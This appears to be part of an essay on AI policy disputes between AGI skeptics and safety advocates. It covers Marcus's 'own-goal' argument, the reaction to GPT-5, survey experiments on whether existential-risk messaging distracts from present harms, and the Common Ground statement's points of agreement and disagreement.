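### Who helped the AI companies?

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), Marcus argued that many safety advocates who wanted to slow AI down had accidentally sped it up by insisting that LLMs would soon change the world. In his account, this gave AI companies free publicity from people who seemed independent of them, which helped make the companies rich on the promise of AGI and persuaded the White House that LLMs were critical to the nation's survival.

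Marcus wrote this after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Amodei had resisted letting the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no person in the loop. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, rejected those limits and made a deal with OpenAI. Marcus suggested that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype." Marcus feared that governments would start using unreliable AI in war, that dramatic forecasts would draw attention away from cybercrime and deepfake pornography, and that nobody would listen to warnings when real AGI arrived.

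The last of these fears is plausible, and people who gave very early dates for AGI are partly responsible for it. The larger claim is harder to support. The companies had their own reasons to promote AGI, and investors could see how many people were using ChatGPT. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly complains that the promise of AGI tilts policy debates, but it blames the companies that constantly repeat that promise. To show that safety advocates made an important difference, Marcus would need evidence that investors or officials acted on their warnings, but he offers mostly a sequence of events.

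Marcus wrote that he fully agreed with these advocates on the need to prepare for the future, and that even 10 or 20 years would not be a lot of time. But he disagreed with them about where to begin, and thought preparation should start with a realistic view of present systems.

Safety advocates make the reverse accusation, that doubts about AGI give governments an excuse to do nothing. Their best evidence comes from August 2025, when OpenAI's release of GPT-5 disappointed many people. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* warned that the botched release might badly mislead Washington into thinking that progress toward AGI had stalled, and lead to poor decisions.

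Two days after the release, David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong." Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his argument. As he described them, those narratives predicted that one leading model would rapidly improve itself and leave the rest behind. Instead, he wrote, the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking each other, and different models were good at different things. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that he was pleased to see five major American companies competing, though he admitted that this could change. Krishnan went further and wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong."

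Neither conclusion follows from a disappointing product. Close competition is evidence against a single company pulling far ahead, but several companies could still reach AGI within months of each other. Sacks himself saw strong improvement in the models. Marcus was at least as disappointed by GPT-5, but when he wrote about it a month later, he still asked for regulation.

It is also doubtful that skepticism about AGI caused the administration's policy. Trump had revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI in January 2025, long before GPT-5, and the White House had supported the moratorium on state laws. In 2025 officials opposed regulation on the grounds that AGI seemed far away. By September 2026 industry leaders were openly talking about the arrival of AGI, but officials still refused to slow down, and Bessent argued that AI was too important for that. Officials had used one argument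 made by skeptics and one made by safety advocates, but neither seems to have changed the government's mind.

### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

A longstanding criticism of safety advocates is that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

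Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, or to read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

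| Effect of reading about existential risk, compared with reading nothing | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capacity to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
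| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significance after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. The headlines reliably made people more worried about existential harm, but only by about 7% of the scale. Only the drop of 0.42 supports the claim of distraction, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

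*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as showing that the charge "simply is not true." That is too strong. The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss other harms, but participants read a few headlines once and could rate every danger highly if they wanted to. Richards and colleagues were worried about competition for limited legislative time and foundation money, which a survey of attitudes doesn't measure.

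Safety advocates may still want to talk more about present harms, because those seem to bring in more supporters. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture themselves in such a disaster. They say concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. But that concern may not lead anyone to call a legislator, and people who join a campaign over jobs may not stay for one about superintelligence.

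Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of risk rather than the date of AGI, so we can't tell from their results whether doubts about AGI make people willing to wait for regulation. Researchers could test this directly by giving randomly chosen groups the same description of AGI with different arrival dates, such as 2030 and 2070, and asking which rules they would support today.

### Eleven points of agreement

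The most detailed attempt at an alliance came from two groups with very different forecasts. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The other was Narayanan and Kapoor. Some members of the two groups attended a CSET workshop in July 2025, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, then drafted a joint text, which Asterisk published that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

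The authors defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and cheaper. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that its arrival in the next decade would not be normal at all. Kokotajlo's median date for it was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, and all six authors thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. They also thought AI might soon match experts on most existing benchmarks but still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

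They had more to agree on in policy than those dates suggest:

- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test systems during training as well as after it.
- Whistleblowers and independent researchers need stronger legal protection.
- Governments need their own experts to follow the technology.
- Nobody should give current AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centers.
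- Rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous if it happened in secret.

They supported these measures for partly different reasons. Kokotajlo and his colleagues want outsiders to know if a company is close to automating its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such automation would lead to superintelligence, but they think the public should know about safety incidents and how well companies' safeguards work. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized", because people agree on a rule but not on why it is right. In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that people worried about near-term AI and people worried about long-term AI should look for such agreements.

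A simple calculation shows why audits are easier to agree on than a pause. Suppose that people score each measure by how much good it would do:

| | Audits | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if AGI arrives within ten years | 5 | 20 |
| Benefit if it does not | 3 | 0 |
| Cost | 2 | 5 |
| Net value if AGI has a 60% chance of arriving | 2.2 | 7 |
| Net value if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving | 1.2 | −3 |

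With these invented numbers, everyone gains from audits, but the pause is worthwhile only to someone who gives AGI more than a 25% chance. The results depend as much on the second row as on the forecast. A skeptic who thinks pausing today's AI would prevent harm worth 6 points even without AGI would value the pause at +2.4. This is roughly Marcus's position in 2026, which explains how he can support a pause without changing his mind about AGI.

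### Where the agreement ends

The joint text doesn't mention a pause. It says that secret self-improvement would be dangerous, but not what a government should do if it found some. Kokotajlo signed the superintelligence statement because he thought it was basically common sense, although he acknowledged that it was not a detailed policy. Narayanan would regulate self-improvement that no longer involved people, which could lead him to support some of the same restrictions later. He and Kokotajlo would still have to agree on what evidence should trigger those restrictions.

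None of the eleven points is about open models. This is a serious omission, since the two sides could want very different rules for them. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather build resilience than try to keep such models scarce. Someone who expects those models to help people build biological weapons soon may not want to rely on defenses that don't exist yet. The same problem came up in the debate over SB 1047. As Marcus read the bill, developers would not have to be able to shut down open models after release. This made the bill easier for open-source developers to accept, but it also meant that the bill offered little protection if one of those models turned out to be dangerous.

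The two sides disagree most about what to do first. Both agree in their joint text that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor think other means of control can manage AI's effects. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect those means to fail as AI becomes more superhuman, so they consider solving alignment extremely important. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they also reject the idea that society can set some risks aside as speculative or put off preparing for those that are not immediate.

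The joint text also did not represent the views of every AGI skeptic. Its coauthors agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, because people benefit from AI and learn more about its weaknesses. Ten months later, Marcus was calling for a boycott of generative AI. Recruiting him to an alliance based on the text would be harder than it was for the coauthors to agree with each other.

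Disagreements about priorities matter less when a legislature can pass more than one law. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who sponsored SB 1047, told a critic in 2024 that his bill was one piece of a puzzle and that he had also supported bills on deepfakes. In 2025 California enacted both SB 53, which deals mainly with catastrophic risks, and a law on companion chatbots. Supporters of each could get what they wanted without agreeing on which problem was more important. They may not have that option in Congress, which passes far fewer AI laws.
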